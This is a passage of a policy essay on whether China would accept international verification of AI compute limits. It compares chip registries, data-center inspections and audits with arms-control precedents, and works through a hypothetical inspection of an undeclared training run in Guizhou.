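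The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and prohibiting groups of more than 16 top chips outside monitored sites. China would get one of the first two seats on the governing council, which suits its demand for equal treatment. But training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times the permitted number of calculations. Inspectors would also have ongoing access to the chips at first, whereas visits to Chinese chemical plants normally last one to four days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for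 such an agreement.

### Measures and their precedents

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely China would be to accept each measure by the end of 2031 if the United States accepted the same terms.

| Measure | Closest precedent | Chance | Conditions China would probably attach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports and exchanges on testing | Missile launch notices to Russia | 90% | No outside check on the reports |
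| Satellite monitoring as agreed evidence | National technical means in the test ban treaty | 60% | Lawful collection; no duty to hand over power records |
| Chip registry | Declarations of chemical plants | 35% | Amnesty for smuggled chips; confidential figures; looser export controls |
| Routine inspection of civilian data centers | Chemical plant inspections | 35% | International staff; managed access; no military sites |
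| Location verification | Test ban monitoring stations | 20% | Chinese institutions run the servers in China; no remote shutdown |
| Challenge inspection | On-site inspection under the test ban treaty | 15% | A green light vote; no evidence from spies |
| Audits of training records | The 2022 agreement on auditors | 15% | Chinese officials present; state and military work exempt |
| Monitoring devices on chips | Sealed boxes for checking warheads, which no treaty has used | 10% | Joint design; each side can take samples apart |

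The chances of China accepting each measure are linked, because a government willing to admit inspectors would probably already have accepted a registry. But more intrusive measures are not always less likely to be accepted. Location verification reveals less than a visit does, but China already associates it with export controls and remote shutdown. A visit to a data center seems closer to the inspections China hosts at its chemical plants about 20 times a year.

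Audits score low despite the auditor agreement, because several big state-owned firms escaped those inspections by leaving the American market first.

Monitoring devices score lowest mainly for political reasons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The technology could therefore be ready well before China is willing to use it.

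### An American tip about a Chinese data center

Suppose China and the United States belong to a treaty that requires members to declare large training runs, and a council of 25 states oversees it. The United States says that a data center in Guizhou has used 30,000 of its 40,000 chips for an undeclared run over the past 30 days, and asks the treaty's agency to inspect.

**Evidence.** China would probably want an inspection request to be based on the agency's own monitoring. It might accept satellite images, as it did in the test ban talks, but would try to exclude informants and hacked files. That exclusion would matter more for AI than for nuclear tests, because satellites cannot show what a data center's chips are doing and the best evidence would often come from an employee. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work well, but a Chinese engineer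 who tipped off foreigners could be prosecuted for leaking state secrets.

**Votes.** China would want a green light rule, which requires the council to approve each inspection. The test ban treaty requires 30 of 51 votes. The same share in a council of 25 would be 15, so 11 members could block an inspection. Under the two-thirds majority China originally wanted, nine could. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a powerful country or its friends. China might like to avoid a public American accusation, but it would probably dislike giving up the vote on inspections even more.

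**Inspectors.** China would insist on international staff without Americans. This would be a normal request, since the test ban treaty already keeps nationals of the accusing and accused countries off the team. But it would make qualified inspectors harder to recruit, because many people who understand large training runs work for American or Chinese companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

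Under managed access, China would let inspectors count chips and look at the cabling, but would hide customers' names, code and any hall it called military.

**Reciprocity.** China would want the right to request the same kind of visit in the United States, and might well use it soon afterwards.

Whether the inspection would work depends mostly on managed access. If the team arrived within a week, as the test ban treaty requires, the operators would still have time to stop the run, which takes minutes, and carry the model away on a portable drive. They would have more trouble explaining what the chips had been doing. Over 30 days, 40,000 chips provide 28.8 million chip-hours, and the hidden run would have used 21.6 million of them, or 75%. If electricity records showed that the chips had been busy, the operators would have to invent three-quarters of the center's work log. Inspectors who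 picked three equal-sized entries at random and reran them would have a 98% chance of choosing at least one false entry.

If the 30,000 chips were in a hall that China had declared military, the inspectors would see none of those entries and would probably find nothing. Spreading the run across ten such centers, with 3,000 chips in each, would also help to hide it, because only 7.5% of each log would be false. Inspectors would be at only one of the ten sites, and checking three entries there would give them a 21% chance of picking a false one. They would need to check 39 to reach 95%.

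Monitoring on the terms China would most likely accept could therefore catch a careless company but would probably miss a determined government. Sealed recorders already running before a tip came in would help more than a faster visit afterward. China already hosts permanent instruments for the test ban treaty, but its own institutions run them, and they don't record Chinese commercial secrets.

The timing of the tip also matters. If it had come on the last day of the run, the inspectors could only have confirmed that the model existed. Daley cautions that such a late confirmation would provide information but no warning.

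### Whether Washington would accept the same terms

Equal inspections would be riskier for the United States than for China in one respect, because American companies have far more computing power and more advanced models to protect. President Trump rejects global regulation of AI. In September, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* urges American negotiators to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs". Beijing can therefore support AI governance in general terms without having to say whether it would admit inspectors, much as it has done with biological weapons since 2001.

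American companies are more willing to coordinate. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI has also endorsed coordination, but neither company's statement includes an offer to let foreign inspectors into a data center.

The United States might accept AI inspections on terms like those it set for the chemical convention. The 1998 law implementing that convention let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If Washington took similar exemptions for AI, China would surely demand them too. An agency that could not take records out of either country, or enter any site that a president called sensitive, would have little chance of finding the run in Guizhou.

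American reluctance also lowers every estimate in the table. If there is a 20% chance that Washington offers equal terms by 2031, the overall chance of routine inspections at Chinese data centers by then is about 7%.

A trial would be much easier to arrange than a treaty. Belfield suggests that an international agency could start with practice audits of data centers. Each government could choose one commercial site, so that neither had to expose a military facility, and let a mixed team count the chips and check a week of records. China's response to the offer would be better evidence of its position on AI monitoring than any precedent from chemical or nuclear arms control.
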